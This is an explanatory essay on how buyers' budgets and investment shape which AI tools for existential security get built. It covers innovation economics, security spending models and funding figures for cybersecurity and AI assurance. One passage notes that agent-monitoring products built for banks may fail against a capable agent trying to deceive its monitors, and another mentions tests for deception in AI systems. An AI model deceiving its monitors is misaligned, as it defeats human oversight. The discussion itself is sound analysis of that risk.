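# How commercial demand shapes which AI tools for existential security get built

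## What are AI tools for existential security, and why might buyers decide which exist?

An existential-security tool is an AI application intended to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a tool might detect an outbreak early or check that a rival laboratory is keeping its promises. Most writing on AI and existential risk instead treats AI as a source of danger, such as a system that escapes human control or one that helps a terrorist design a virus.

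Some of these tools have obvious customers. Companies, for example, pay for software that finds holes in their networks. It is much harder to name the customer for software that would verify a treaty on AI development, or for a free public fact-checker. A common worry is therefore that security tools will attract investors, while tools for working out the truth and reaching agreements will depend on donations. Which tools exist when a crisis comes would then depend on what buyers will pay for rather than on what matters most.

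### Three clusters of tools

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) sorts the promising applications into three clusters, one for each step in getting through a danger: identifying the challenges, agreeing on what to do about them, and doing it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

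Epistemic applications help people see what is true and what is likely to happen. An AI forecasting system, for example, could estimate the probability that a new weapon will become feasible by a given date. If its public track record were good enough, parties who distrust one another could at least start from the same expectations. Epistemic applications also include collective-epistemics tools, which help many people at once judge what is true or whom to trust. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes one that would show readers how reliable a speaker has been on a given topic.

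Coordination-enabling applications are for groups whose separate incentives keep them from an outcome they would all prefer. For example, two states may both prefer slow AI development to a race but refuse to sign a treaty, because neither can check on the other and neither will let foreign inspectors near its secrets. An AI inspector could examine the sensitive records and report only whether the state had complied. Deliberation tools, which help a large group discuss a question and find common ground, are closely related, and Forethought's sketches place fast group facilitation next to automated negotiation.

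Risk-targeted applications each address one threat. A screening system for DNA orders would flag the sequence of a dangerous virus before a synthesis company produced it. This cluster also includes security software and tools that automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not regard the scheme as definitive, and they warn that some of the tools could do harm. For example, a small clique with better coordination tools might take power and keep it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, similarly warns that software that finds vulnerabilities for defenders can also find them for attackers. So "existential security" describes what the tools are meant to achieve, and it is not necessarily bad if the market leaves one of them unbuilt.

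### Why a few months might matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that deliberate effort might speed up the most lucrative applications by only weeks or months, and those with weaker incentives by many months or even years. They argue that such small gains matter because AI is progressing quickly. A short delay can leave a protective tool far behind the systems it has to deal with, and a short acceleration can mean that the tool arrives before the danger it addresses rather than after.

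Suppose, for example, that AI systems able to design a dangerous virus become widely available in month 20, and that adequate screening of DNA orders would arrive in month 26. The world would be exposed for six months. A grant that speeds up the screening by three months would halve the exposure, and one that speeds it up by six would remove it. If the screening would have arrived in month 12 anyway, the same grants would add almost no safety. If it would have arrived in month 60, a three-month speed-up would still help, but only if the catastrophe had not already happened. The value of a speed-up therefore depends on two dates that nobody knows in advance. The timing argument is sound reasoning about what could happen, but it does not measure how often a few months would be decisive.

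Qureshi, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a problem profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, applies the argument to agreements. Getting verification tools a few months sooner might let developers agree on safety commitments before they build dangerous systems. Qureshi also notes that turning a workable technology into a product can take years. Researchers had proved the mRNA technique behind the COVID-19 vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines came in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add in a footnote that some tools are foundations for others, so delaying one also delays the tools that depend on it.

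Earlier is not always better, though. In *Preparing for Launch* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that works on innovation policy, gives the example of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified. IFP judged in August 2025 that verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would be ruinously expensive then, but might suddenly become affordable as models improved. In such cases, it recommends preparing instead by measuring progress and fixing the slow purchasing rules that would delay deployment later.

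### From a buyer's budget to a tool in use

Buyers might decide which tools exist through a chain of events. When a buyer has a budget, a company can expect revenue, which attracts investment. The company uses the investment to pay engineers, who finish a tool that people then adopt.

Commercial demand is what customers will pay for a product, as distinct from what the product is worth to society. Hospitals, for example, have budgets for protecting their networks, and a founder selling attack-detection software can point to hundreds of such budgets when showing investors a revenue forecast. The investors may then supply venture funding, which is money for a young company in exchange for shares, in the hope of a large return. A fund might buy a fifth of the start-up, which uses the money to hire people to turn a general AI model into something a hospital can install. Each sale makes the next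 forecast more believable.

The likely users of AI tools for treaty verification are a few governments, and governments seldom budget for checking a treaty that nobody has signed. Without those budgets there is no sales forecast, so investors have little basis for funding the tools, however valuable they might be to the world.

Funding for tool development has also come to matter more. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the quality of the underlying models was the main obstacle to epistemic tools two years earlier, but a shortage of serious development effort has since become a bigger one. Forethought is fairly confident that developers could already build several very useful tools that don't yet exist. As AI takes over more of the engineering, it expects the main obstacles to become computing power, adoption and trust, since a tool that people don't trust won't help them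 even if it costs almost nothing to make.

Funders who dislike the result can support the engineering link of the chain with grants, or promise to buy a tool and so supply the missing buyer at the chain's start. The Market Shaping Accelerator (2023), a University of Chicago initiative, distinguishes push funding, which pays for inputs, from pull funding, which rewards outputs and outcomes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used push funding when it awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 for projects to protect societal systems. A prize for the first program that repairs a given class of software flaw would be pull funding. If a grant-funded project fails, the funder has lost the money, because it paid before there were results. Pull funding pays only for results, so the innovators bear that loss and the funder need not guess beforehand which of them will succeed, as the Center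 for Global Development explains.

### Why price and importance come apart

The standard economic explanation of why customers might underpay for something valuable starts with public goods. A public good is non-rival, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning people who do not pay cannot easily be kept from using it. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin, 2021) gives the example of fireworks, which anyone within sight can enjoy. Classifying goods by rivalry and excludability gives four kinds, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives an international example of each.

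| | One user's share leaves less for others | One user's share leaves others' intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-payers can be kept out** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| **Non-payers cannot be kept out** | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate |

Software is rarely rival, since a copy costs almost nothing, so its commercial prospects depend on whether sellers can exclude people who don't pay. A vulnerability scanner behind a login is a club good, and a company can sell it by subscription. A developer could also put treaty-verification software behind a login, but its main benefit, a lower chance of a reckless race, would reach everyone, whether or not they had paid.

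If a hypothetical tool costs $50 million to build and the safety it brings is worth $10 to each of 100 million people, the total benefit is $1 billion, twenty times the cost. Yet no individual will spend $50 million to gain $10, and anyone asked to contribute does better by letting others pay. Blomquist and colleagues expect this free riding from states, companies and research institutions alike. They also mention an important exception, which they take from the economist Mancur Olson. An actor may provide the good alone if its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. For example, a large state that valued the tool at $60 million would have reason to pay for it even if the rest of the world contributed nothing.

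The other standard concept is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When attackers compromised the software supplier SolarWinds, they reached thousands of organisations through that one company. A supplier deciding how much to spend on security counts its own likely losses, but has much less reason to count the losses of its customers' customers. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that firms generally invest only up to the point where private benefit equals private cost, so a market left to itself will supply too little defence. This complicates the common worry, because security is supposed to have plenty of customers, and even strong demand for a kind of tool can fall short of what society needs.

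Let *c* be the cost of building a tool, *b* the revenue its maker can collect, and *B* its benefit to everyone. A company builds the tool if *b* is greater than *c*, and society gains from it if *B* is greater than *c*. The tools to worry about are those for which *b* < *c* < *B*, which would benefit society but go unbuilt.

The size of *B* for existential risk is very uncertain, but *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) offers an estimate. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion, double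 the $150 billion a year that the federal government spends on all research and development (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026, *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*). The result depends heavily on how much risk the spending would remove, which nobody knows. It is also an estimate of what people would rationally give up for safety, and a start-up has no way to collect that money from them.

Actual spending looks small beside such figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds a funding gap in societal resilience to AI, partly because developers bear only some of the harm their systems could cause. The investments it lists include a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and British seed grants of up to £4 million in total. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The report also lists a much larger commitment, the OpenAI Foundation's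 pledge of $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience. That sum is not a single year's spending, however, and it also covers curing diseases, so the share that will reach protective tools is unclear.

### The Launch Sequence

IFP came to the same worry from innovation policy. *Preparing for Launch* is the foreword to IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of proposals for projects that IFP thinks the United States needs and will not get soon enough by default. It describes two problems. The first is that many benefits of AI may come late or not at all, because some applications create public goods, "which markets tend to undersupply", and others need large sums upfront for an uncertain result. IFP's examples include AI that checks whether scientific studies replicate, and research on treatments that nobody can patent. The second is that AI may bring risks that industry has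 little reason to solve. IFP grants that the leading laboratories have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but worries that the risk to the public could be far larger than that incentive.

Seven of the sixteen original proposals concern security, including a plan to automatically rewrite critical open-source code to remove a common class of memory flaw. This is in tension with the idea that commercial demand is enough to get security tools built. The plan's author later obtained philanthropic grants to explore founding a nonprofit. When IFP called for further proposals in January 2026, it added a category for adapting institutions, which includes fact-checking, tracing information to its origin, and infrastructure for bargaining. It also said that it would consider only projects that address a market failure or a policy gap. The collection is a useful list of what informed people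 believe is missing, but it cannot show that markets neglect such tools more than others, because IFP chose the entries on the assumption that they do.

### Two claims inside the worry

Commercial demand steers development if inventors and investors change what they build or fund when expected revenue changes. They might not change much. Curiosity, public grants and the general progress of AI models also produce tools, and some people expect the market to supply the neglected ones in any case.

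Judging whether demand steers development away from the most important tools requires a ranking of tools by importance that does not depend on their price. No agreed ranking exists, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt present their own priorities as a guess. Demand could also steer development without steering it away from what matters most, since buyers sometimes pay for the right thing for their own reasons. Qureshi, for example, expects financial traders to pay for AI forecasting and sees far less commercial pressure behind forecasts of other things. If a system trained to predict markets also predicted dangerous technologies well, demand would have steered development very strongly, and the world would have benefited. If the skill did not carry over, the same spending would have produced better trades without giving governments better warning.

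## How strongly does expected revenue steer what inventors work on?

In 1966 the economist Jacob Schmookler found that industries with larger sales also produced more inventions, and argued that the sales largely came first. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because a good invention also creates sales. Later economists therefore looked for markets that grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to the technology. Many of the best cases come from medicine, where public records show which drugs and vaccines companies tried to develop.

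### Bigger markets and new drugs

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boomers. As that generation reached middle age, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, whatever was happening in the laboratories. Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and calculated a potential market *M* for each category *c* in each period *t*:

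*M*(*c*, *t*) = sum over age groups *a* of *u*(*c*, *a*) × *i*(*a*, *t*)

Here *i* is an age group's total income and *u* is the share of that income it spends on drugs in the category. They held *u* fixed, so the potential market could change only with the population and its income, not because a company had launched a better drug. They then compared these changes with the US regulator's drug approvals between 1970 and 2000.

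A 1% increase in the potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs, meaning drugs that were not copies of existing ones. Actual drug use also rose by about 4%, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to the actual market. The result held after controlling for public research funding and the years of life lost to each disease, so neither seems to explain it. But when antibiotics are excluded, the estimate falls from about 4% to 1.7% and is no longer statistically significant.

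In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response. Their preferred estimate is that a 1% larger market leads to about 0.25% more new drugs. If that held over a wide range, a disease with ten times the market would get only about 1.8 times as many new drugs (10 to the power 0.25), compared with ten times as many if the response were proportional. Both studies find that revenue steers drug companies, but how strongly is far from settled.

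### What happened when policy enlarged the market for vaccines

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. All three policies were meant to increase vaccination with existing vaccines, and Finkelstein found no sign that a technical advance had prompted them. Finkelstein could therefore compare the six diseases they affected with 26 others, before and after the policies took effect.

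Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 new clinical trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year, about 2.5 times the earlier level. The response looks smaller in dollars. The hepatitis B policy raised expected revenue by $518 million a year and the flu policy by $98 million, while each trial represented about $16 million of expected spending. For every extra dollar of expected annual revenue, companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research and development. Finkelstein suggests that few candidate vaccines may have been ready to enter trials cheaply.

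The extra trials continued until the data ended in 1999, and approvals rose once a policy had been in place for at least seven years. This suggests that companies developed vaccines they would otherwise not have developed, rather than just bringing forward existing plans. But Finkelstein also estimates that for most of the affected diseases the extra research was a waste for society, because companies were mainly taking sales from one another. In one case, however, the new research was worth more than the increase in vaccination the policy was designed to achieve.

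Finkelstein found no clear increase in the earlier stages of research, as measured by animal trials and successful patent applications. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) examined a still earlier stage, scientific research, after Medicare Part D enlarged the market for prescription drugs. It found no causal relationship between market size and biomedical research over the following decade. The COVID-19 vaccines are a counterexample, since enormous demand produced new science as well as new products, but few markets grow so suddenly.

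For AI tools, general progress in AI models most closely resembles upstream science, and turning a model into something a particular user can rely on most closely resembles a clinical trial. If the parallel holds, buyers have the most influence over which products get finished. Forethought sees a shortage of effort on epistemic tools at that same stage.

Finkelstein saw no sign that a boom in one market drew people away from others, as trials for the unaffected diseases kept rising. Finkelstein argues that trials mainly require money and volunteers, which drug companies can find. AI companies compete for a smaller pool of specialists, so a boom in security software could still draw engineers away from work on treaty verification.

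### Cotton, air conditioners and seeds

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) reviews evidence of the same pattern in several industries outside medicine. During the American Civil War, for example, the Union blockade cut British mills off from American cotton. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle. Inventors responded with a surge of patents for spinning machinery, while patents for weaving, where the change of cotton mattered less, showed no such jump. A study of the Sears catalogue between 1958 and 1993 found that air conditioners became more energy-efficient when energy prices rose, although the overall pace of improvement did not change significantly. Money may therefore change the direction of innovation more readily than its total amount.

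In agriculture, for example, seed developers breed crops to resist the pests of the United States and other Western countries, and these varieties do less well against the pests of poorer countries. One estimate in Acemoglu's review is that world farm output could be about 58% higher if innovation were better aimed at conditions in less developed economies.

### How much of the value inventors keep

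Inventors can respond only to the part of an invention's value that they expect to collect. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) estimated that this part was a tiny fraction of the benefit to society in the American economy outside farming. A 2004 version of the study put the share at about 2.2%, with nearly all the rest going to consumers.

The hypothetical tool from earlier costs $50 million to build and is worth $1 billion to society. If its maker kept 2.2% of that value, it would collect $22 million and lose $28 million. But 2.2% is an average across the whole economy, and some companies keep far more. For instance, the maker of security software behind a login should keep a larger share than the maker of a free fact-checker.

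If every inventor kept exactly 2.2% of the value they created, they would invent too little, but they would still rank their projects correctly, because the most valuable inventions would bring in the most revenue. The ranking goes wrong when the share differs from one kind of invention to another.

### Why prevention can earn less than cure

In *Preventives Versus Treatments*, Kremer and Snyder (2015) consider a disease that does $100 of harm to anyone who catches it, and a single company that could sell either a vaccine or a cure to 100 people. Both products work perfectly and cost nothing to manufacture.

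Suppose everyone has a 19% chance of falling ill. The company can sell the vaccine to all 100 people at $19 each, or wait and sell the cure to the 19 who fall ill at $100 each. Either way it earns $1,900, the whole value of eliminating the disease.

Now suppose that 10 people are certain to fall ill and the other 90 have a 10% chance. On average 19 people still fall ill, so the cure still earns $1,900. But the company cannot tell who is at high risk, so it must charge everyone the same price for the vaccine. At $100 only the 10 high-risk people buy it, and at $10 all 100 do. Either price brings in $1,000. The vaccine is worth as much to society as before, but the company has lost almost half the revenue.

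If the vaccine costs slightly more than $1,000 to develop and the cure slightly less than $1,900, the company will develop the cure, and society will spend nearly $900 more than necessary. This gap can grow much larger. If we add 900 people with a 1% risk, the cure brings in another $900, while the vaccine still brings in at most $1,000.

Kremer and Snyder estimate that an HIV vaccine sold privately in the United States would earn 26% to 38% as much as a cure. They also find that companies are up to 40 percentage points less likely to have developed vaccines for diseases whose risk, like HIV's, is concentrated in a small part of the population, but no less likely to have developed drugs for them. Low returns on prevention are one reason for schemes such as the advance commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines.

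*Vaccines* (2004), a Marginal Revolution blog post about an early version of the argument, doubts that the effect matters much, first because drug companies compete. If a vaccine would make money, some company without a cure to protect should develop it. That reply works if the vaccine in the example costs $800 to develop, but at $1,100 no company can recover the money, however many compete. The economists' own later work limits the argument more seriously. When Kremer and Snyder (2018), in *Preventives Versus Treatments Redux*, extended the HIV calculation to the whole world and included differences in income, the bias slightly reversed in favor of vaccines. A vaccine seller could capture 44% of the value, compared with 38% for a drug seller.

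The argument applies only partly to AI tools, because it depends on buyers facing different risks that the seller cannot observe. A catastrophe that would kill everyone is closer to the first case, in which all 100 people have the same risk and the vaccine earns as much as the cure. There, the seller cannot collect that revenue because of the public-good problem. But the arithmetic would apply again if people disagreed about how likely the catastrophe was, because the seller would face a few alarmed buyers willing to pay a lot and many unworried ones willing to pay little. For ordinary cyberattacks, sellers can reduce the problem by charging a bank more than a bakery.

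### When the market chooses the wrong direction

Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics in the 2010s and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, which lack good evidence of effectiveness. Acemoglu asks how far such mismatches distort innovation. In the model, scientists choose between two kinds of technology that can partly replace each other, and they work on the more profitable one. Profits are a poor guide to social value for two main reasons. One technology may have harmful externalities, as fossil fuels do, or it may carry a higher markup (the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit) without being more useful.

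Two quantities decide how strongly the mix of technologies responds. One, σ, measures how easily users can substitute one kind for the other. The other, δ, measures how much past advances in a field make further advances there easier. In the long run, when one kind's market grows by 1% relative to the other's, the relative level of its technology changes by

(σ − 1) / (1 − δσ) per cent.

For industrial automation, Acemoglu estimates σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23, which gives a shift of about 1.14%. A higher δ would make the shift larger, because an early lead then attracts more research. If σ is below 1, innovation instead moves towards the technology that has fallen behind. This seems to have happened after the Dust Bowl ruined soils in the American Midwest, when agricultural innovation shifted towards the crops that had suffered most.

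Acemoglu then estimates how far the market's mix is from the best one in three industries.

| Technologies compared | Best ratio, as a share of the market's ratio | Estimated welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automation relative to other technologies | 79–82% | About 1% |
| Cure relative to prevention | 43–45% | 5–6% of health-care consumption |
| Fossil-fuel cars relative to cleaner cars | 44–57% | 2–3% |

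On these figures, the market produces more than twice as much curative technology, relative to preventive technology, as would be best. The health estimate rests on thin data, so the finding that the market favors cures too much is more credible than the estimate of how much. Acemoglu had no detailed records that separated preventive from curative research, so he estimated the response from medical articles on 279 diseases. The estimated markups, nearly four times as high for cures, rely on company accounts that Acemoglu calls "simply suggestive".

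This approach is attractive because a government can correct a measured harm or markup without guessing which inventions will succeed. For existential security, measurement is the hard part, because nobody knows how much risk a treaty-verification tool would remove.

Acemoglu describes another distortion, which comes from researchers rather than customers. In this account, many AI researchers most covet advances that match human performance, which draws them towards automation and away from tools that help people do their own work better. Acemoglu offers this as a possible example of such a distortion and does not measure it. If it is right, tools that help people judge evidence or reach agreements might be unfashionable among researchers as well as unprofitable, and more revenue would fix only the lack of profit.

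### What revenue leaves unexplained

Expected revenue can strongly influence what inventors work on without explaining most of what gets invented. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the number of new drugs in a field depends on the size of the market and on how productive research is in that field. Their statistical method removes lasting differences between fields, which isolates the effect of market size but does not show how much it matters compared with scientific opportunity. Some diseases have few drugs because nobody knows how to treat them. Luck also matters. Viagra, for example, came out of research on high blood pressure and angina.

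Motives other than profit matter most at the start of a project. In Finkelstein's data, for-profit companies ran more than 99% of the vaccine trials but filed only 60% of the successful patent applications. A researcher may begin a project out of curiosity, and the founder of an AI company out of fear of a catastrophe. As a project becomes more expensive, it becomes harder to continue without customers or donors.

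General-purpose AI models make a tool's development depend less on demand from its own market. A drug for heart disease rarely treats malaria, but a model that companies train to sell to office workers can also compare the clauses of a treaty, so treaty negotiators benefit from office workers' demand. The negotiators may still need someone to test the model on confidential negotiations and adapt it to their rules, and they have to pay for that from their own budgets.

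Development costs also differ. When Acemoglu and Linn wrote, bringing a non-generic drug to market cost around $800 million and required a regulator's approval. Finkelstein warns that the vaccine results may generalize poorly even to surgical procedures, which other people develop differently. Software differs from vaccines even more. A small team can write a first version for a tiny fraction of the cost of a drug, and AI-written code makes this cheaper, so weak demand may be less of an obstacle than the medical studies imply. But a verification tool for two rival governments would also need money for security audits that both sides accept and for staff to maintain it as long as the treaty lasts.

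## Why do customers pay for security tools, and which security needs do they leave out?

When criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, the hospital suffers much of the damage. It has to restore its systems and cancel surgeries, and it may face fines and lawsuits. A company that sells attack-detection software can therefore offer to save the hospital money. The software protects the hospital even if no other hospital buys it, so the hospital has little reason to wait for others to pay.

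Security software also has an obvious buyer. Many large organisations employ a chief information security officer, who has a budget for preventing breaches and takes much of the blame when they happen. Others press the officer to spend. Insurers may ask about the organisation's defences before offering cover, auditors check that those defences exist, and regulators can punish an organisation that neglected them. These pressures continue in a recession. *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025), from the financial data company PitchBook, reports that security budgets have held up through periods of economic stress. Over 20 years, security spending has grown roughly three times as fast as the world economy.

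Regulators matter because customers often cannot tell good security from bad. A bank's clients, for instance, cannot inspect its defences. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models this situation and finds that companies spend too little on security, even though they may try to attract clients by signalling that they are well protected. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security, or by making companies bear the cost of attacks that would otherwise fall on their clients. Either rule would also increase sales of security tools.

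AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are adding to the demand. Whiting (2026), in *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026*, quotes Yotam Segev, chief executive of the security company Cyera, who says large companies need to trust what AI agents can see and do before they use more of them. Segev has a commercial interest in this claim, but his reasoning is plausible. A company that wants an agent to read its contracts also needs to stop the agent from sending them to a competitor. Security then lets the customer use a product it already wants, as well as preventing losses.

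### How much security is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The vulnerability *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company buys no extra protection. The potential loss *L* is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks at all. If the company spends *z* on protection, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). The company's expected gain is the loss it avoids minus what it spends:

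[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The company should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Where that point lies depends on how quickly *S* falls. Gordon and Loeb assume that the first dollars do the most good, and they study two families of functions with this property. In one of them,

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v*^(α*z* + 1),

where α measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar then removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If the first dollar prevents *x* dollars of expected loss, the best amount to spend works out as

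*z* = *vL* × ln(*x*) / *x*.

When *x* is below 1, the first dollar saves less than it costs, so the company should spend nothing. When *x* is 100, protection is so effective that spending about 5% of *vL* is enough. The fraction ln(*x*)/*x* reaches its maximum of 1/*e*, or about 37%, when *x* equals *e* (about 2.72). The company should therefore never spend more than about 37% of *vL*, the loss it would expect without extra protection. The same limit holds for the other family of functions, and it falls to 25% in the simplest version of that family.

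Suppose attackers are certain to target a software supplier, their attack has a 10% chance of success, and a breach would cost the supplier $50 million. The supplier's expected loss is $5 million, so it should spend at most about $1.8 million on security. If that ceiling is also the best amount to spend, the spending cuts the chance of a breach from 10% to 3.7%, and the supplier has no financial reason to cut it further.

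If a breach would also cost the supplier's customers and other outsiders $950 million, the total harm would be $1 billion, and the ceiling on worthwhile spending would rise to about $37 million. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) show in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* that counting outsiders' losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of those outsiders' expected loss. Here that expected loss is $95 million, so the increase is at most about $35 million.

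The amount of spending that is best for society can be far below the ceiling. If protection works exactly as well as it did when the supplier spent $1.8 million, that amount is about $7.3 million, which would cut the chance of a breach to about 0.2%. The extra $5.5 million would prevent about $35 million of expected harm, but the supplier doesn't spend it because only about $1.7 million of that harm would have fallen on the supplier.

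The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns of the same underinvestment across the American economy. It also notes that many companies share the same vulnerabilities, so breaches can occur across companies in patterns that are hard to predict.

The 37% ceiling holds only for some breach functions. Others can justify spending close to the whole expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company already has some security staff and equipment. They exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets because their company is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million exactly like a certain loss of $1 million. Risk neutrality is a poor way to think about human extinction, so the model can't be used to decide how much to spend on preventing it. The model does show why a well-run company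 with a large security budget can still leave most of a danger to others in place.

### How much money reaches security start-ups

Investors have responded to the demand, but estimates of how much they invest vary. For 2025, the advisory firm Momentum Cyber counted $18 billion in 734 funding rounds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Record cybersecurity deal activity in 2025 sets aggressive tone for 2026* (2026). The recruitment firm Pinpoint Search Group counted $13.97 billion in 392 rounds, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms Secured $14 Billion in Funding in 2025* (2026). Much of the gap may come from small deals. If all of Pinpoint's rounds are also on Momentum Cyber's list, the remaining 342 averaged about $12 million, compared with about $36 million for Pinpoint's. Both firms found rapid growth over 2024, 37% for Momentum Cyber and 47% for Pinpoint.

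Crunchbase, a start-up database, counted $10.6 billion of investment in cybersecurity start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2026, including privacy companies (*So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding*, 2026). Its figure for the second quarter, $4.4 billion, was around 30% lower than both the previous quarter and the same quarter of 2025. But its first counts for the second quarter of 2025 (CryptoRank, *Cybersecurity Funding Surged Higher In Q2*, 2025) and the first quarter of 2026 (CryptoRank, 2026) were much smaller than its later figures for those quarters.

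| Quarter | Crunchbase's first count | Amount implied by its count in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $4.9 billion | About $6.3 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.9 billion | About $6.2 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $4.4 billion | $4.4 billion |

The likely explanation is that some deals enter the database late, so a new count looks low beside older ones that have had time to grow. If we compare only first counts, second-quarter funding fell by about 10% from a year earlier, not 30%.

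A few companies receive a large share of the money. Cyera, which protects companies' data and increasingly controls what AI agents can do with it, raised $600 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $12 billion. In September it raised another $400 million from Goldman Sachs, bringing its total for the year to $1.4 billion (Dina, 2026). The September investment was more than 70 times the British government's seed grants for societal resilience to AI. Investors can hope to sell their shares at a high price, as Wiz's investors did when Google bought the cloud security company for $32 billion (Fortune, 2025).

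AI security became the most heavily funded category of cybersecurity in 2025, by Momentum Cyber's count, SiliconANGLE reports. Figures from the investment firm DataTribe show that in the third quarter of 2026, it accounted for more than a third of American cybersecurity deals at the seed stage, when a start-up raises its first substantial money (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). Most of the AI security start-ups in those deals were building ways to secure AI agents.

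Some of this work could help with existential risk. A system that restricts which files an agent can open and records what it does would limit an agent with dangerous goals as well as a careless one. But a product for banks needs to handle the failures that banks commonly see. It may fail against a much more capable agent that is trying to deceive its monitors, and banks have little reason to pay to find out.

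Later funding rounds favor tools with paying customers even more. Zorz reports that, a few years ago, a start-up could expect to raise a Series A, the round after seed, once it had about $1 million in annual recurring revenue. DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong round closer to $3 million. A start-up that protects against a rare catastrophe might find a sympathetic seed investor, but it would struggle to reach that much revenue.

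Security also attracts far less investment than AI. Security and privacy companies received about 2% of the $510 billion that Crunchbase counted as invested in all start-ups in the first half of 2026.

### What buyers of AI assurance want

AI assurance covers products and services that test, audit, secure or certify AI systems. It matters for existential security because methods for checking a hiring system for bias could be adapted to check whether a powerful model would help someone build a weapon. A large commercial market for assurance might therefore pay for skills and software that the world will later need.

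The market is growing. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms in the United Kingdom supplied AI assurance, employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy, net of what they bought from other businesses. Only 84 specialised in assurance, and most of these were small. But an official study the year before had found just 17 specialists, so their number seems to have risen quickly.

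DSIT projects that the British market could grow by a little over 18% a year, from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion by 2035, if it keeps up the rate of the previous five years. Juniper Ventures, a fund that invests in AI safety start-ups, forecasts a worldwide market of $276 billion by 2030. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output, and the same share of Juniper's total would be about $8 billion, or a little over £6 billion. On that rough comparison, Juniper's forecast would put the British market in 2030 close to the size DSIT thinks possible in 2035. Neither forecast is neutral, because Juniper has money in this market and benefits if others believe in it, and DSIT was promoting the industry.

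The size of the market is also a poor guide to what it will produce. DSIT found that suppliers sell two main kinds of product: advice, training and procedures that help a company decide how to manage its AI, and technical tools that assess the AI systems themselves. Specialist suppliers sell mainly to companies in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, which are already used to checking for risk.

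Most customers seek assurance to protect their reputations, according to the same research. A retailer, for example, might pay to test whether its chatbot insults people, because a screenshot could embarrass the company the next day. Worry about its reputation gives the retailer much less reason to test whether the underlying model could help design a virus, because few people would blame the retailer if the model did so for someone else.

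DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders points in the same direction. It asked which methods of assurance they knew.

| Method | Share of respondents familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) | 35% |

Of the methods on this list, red teaming comes closest to a search for dangerous behavior, and it was the least familiar to respondents. The survey dates from 2024, before companies began to use AI agents widely, so familiarity may have risen since. Companies may also know about a method without buying it.

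Independent suppliers face weak demand, and DSIT also found that limited access to information about new models holds them back. A start-up may have a good test for deception in AI systems and a customer who wants the result, but it also needs the developer's permission if the test requires access to the model's inner workings.

### Which customers want safe AI

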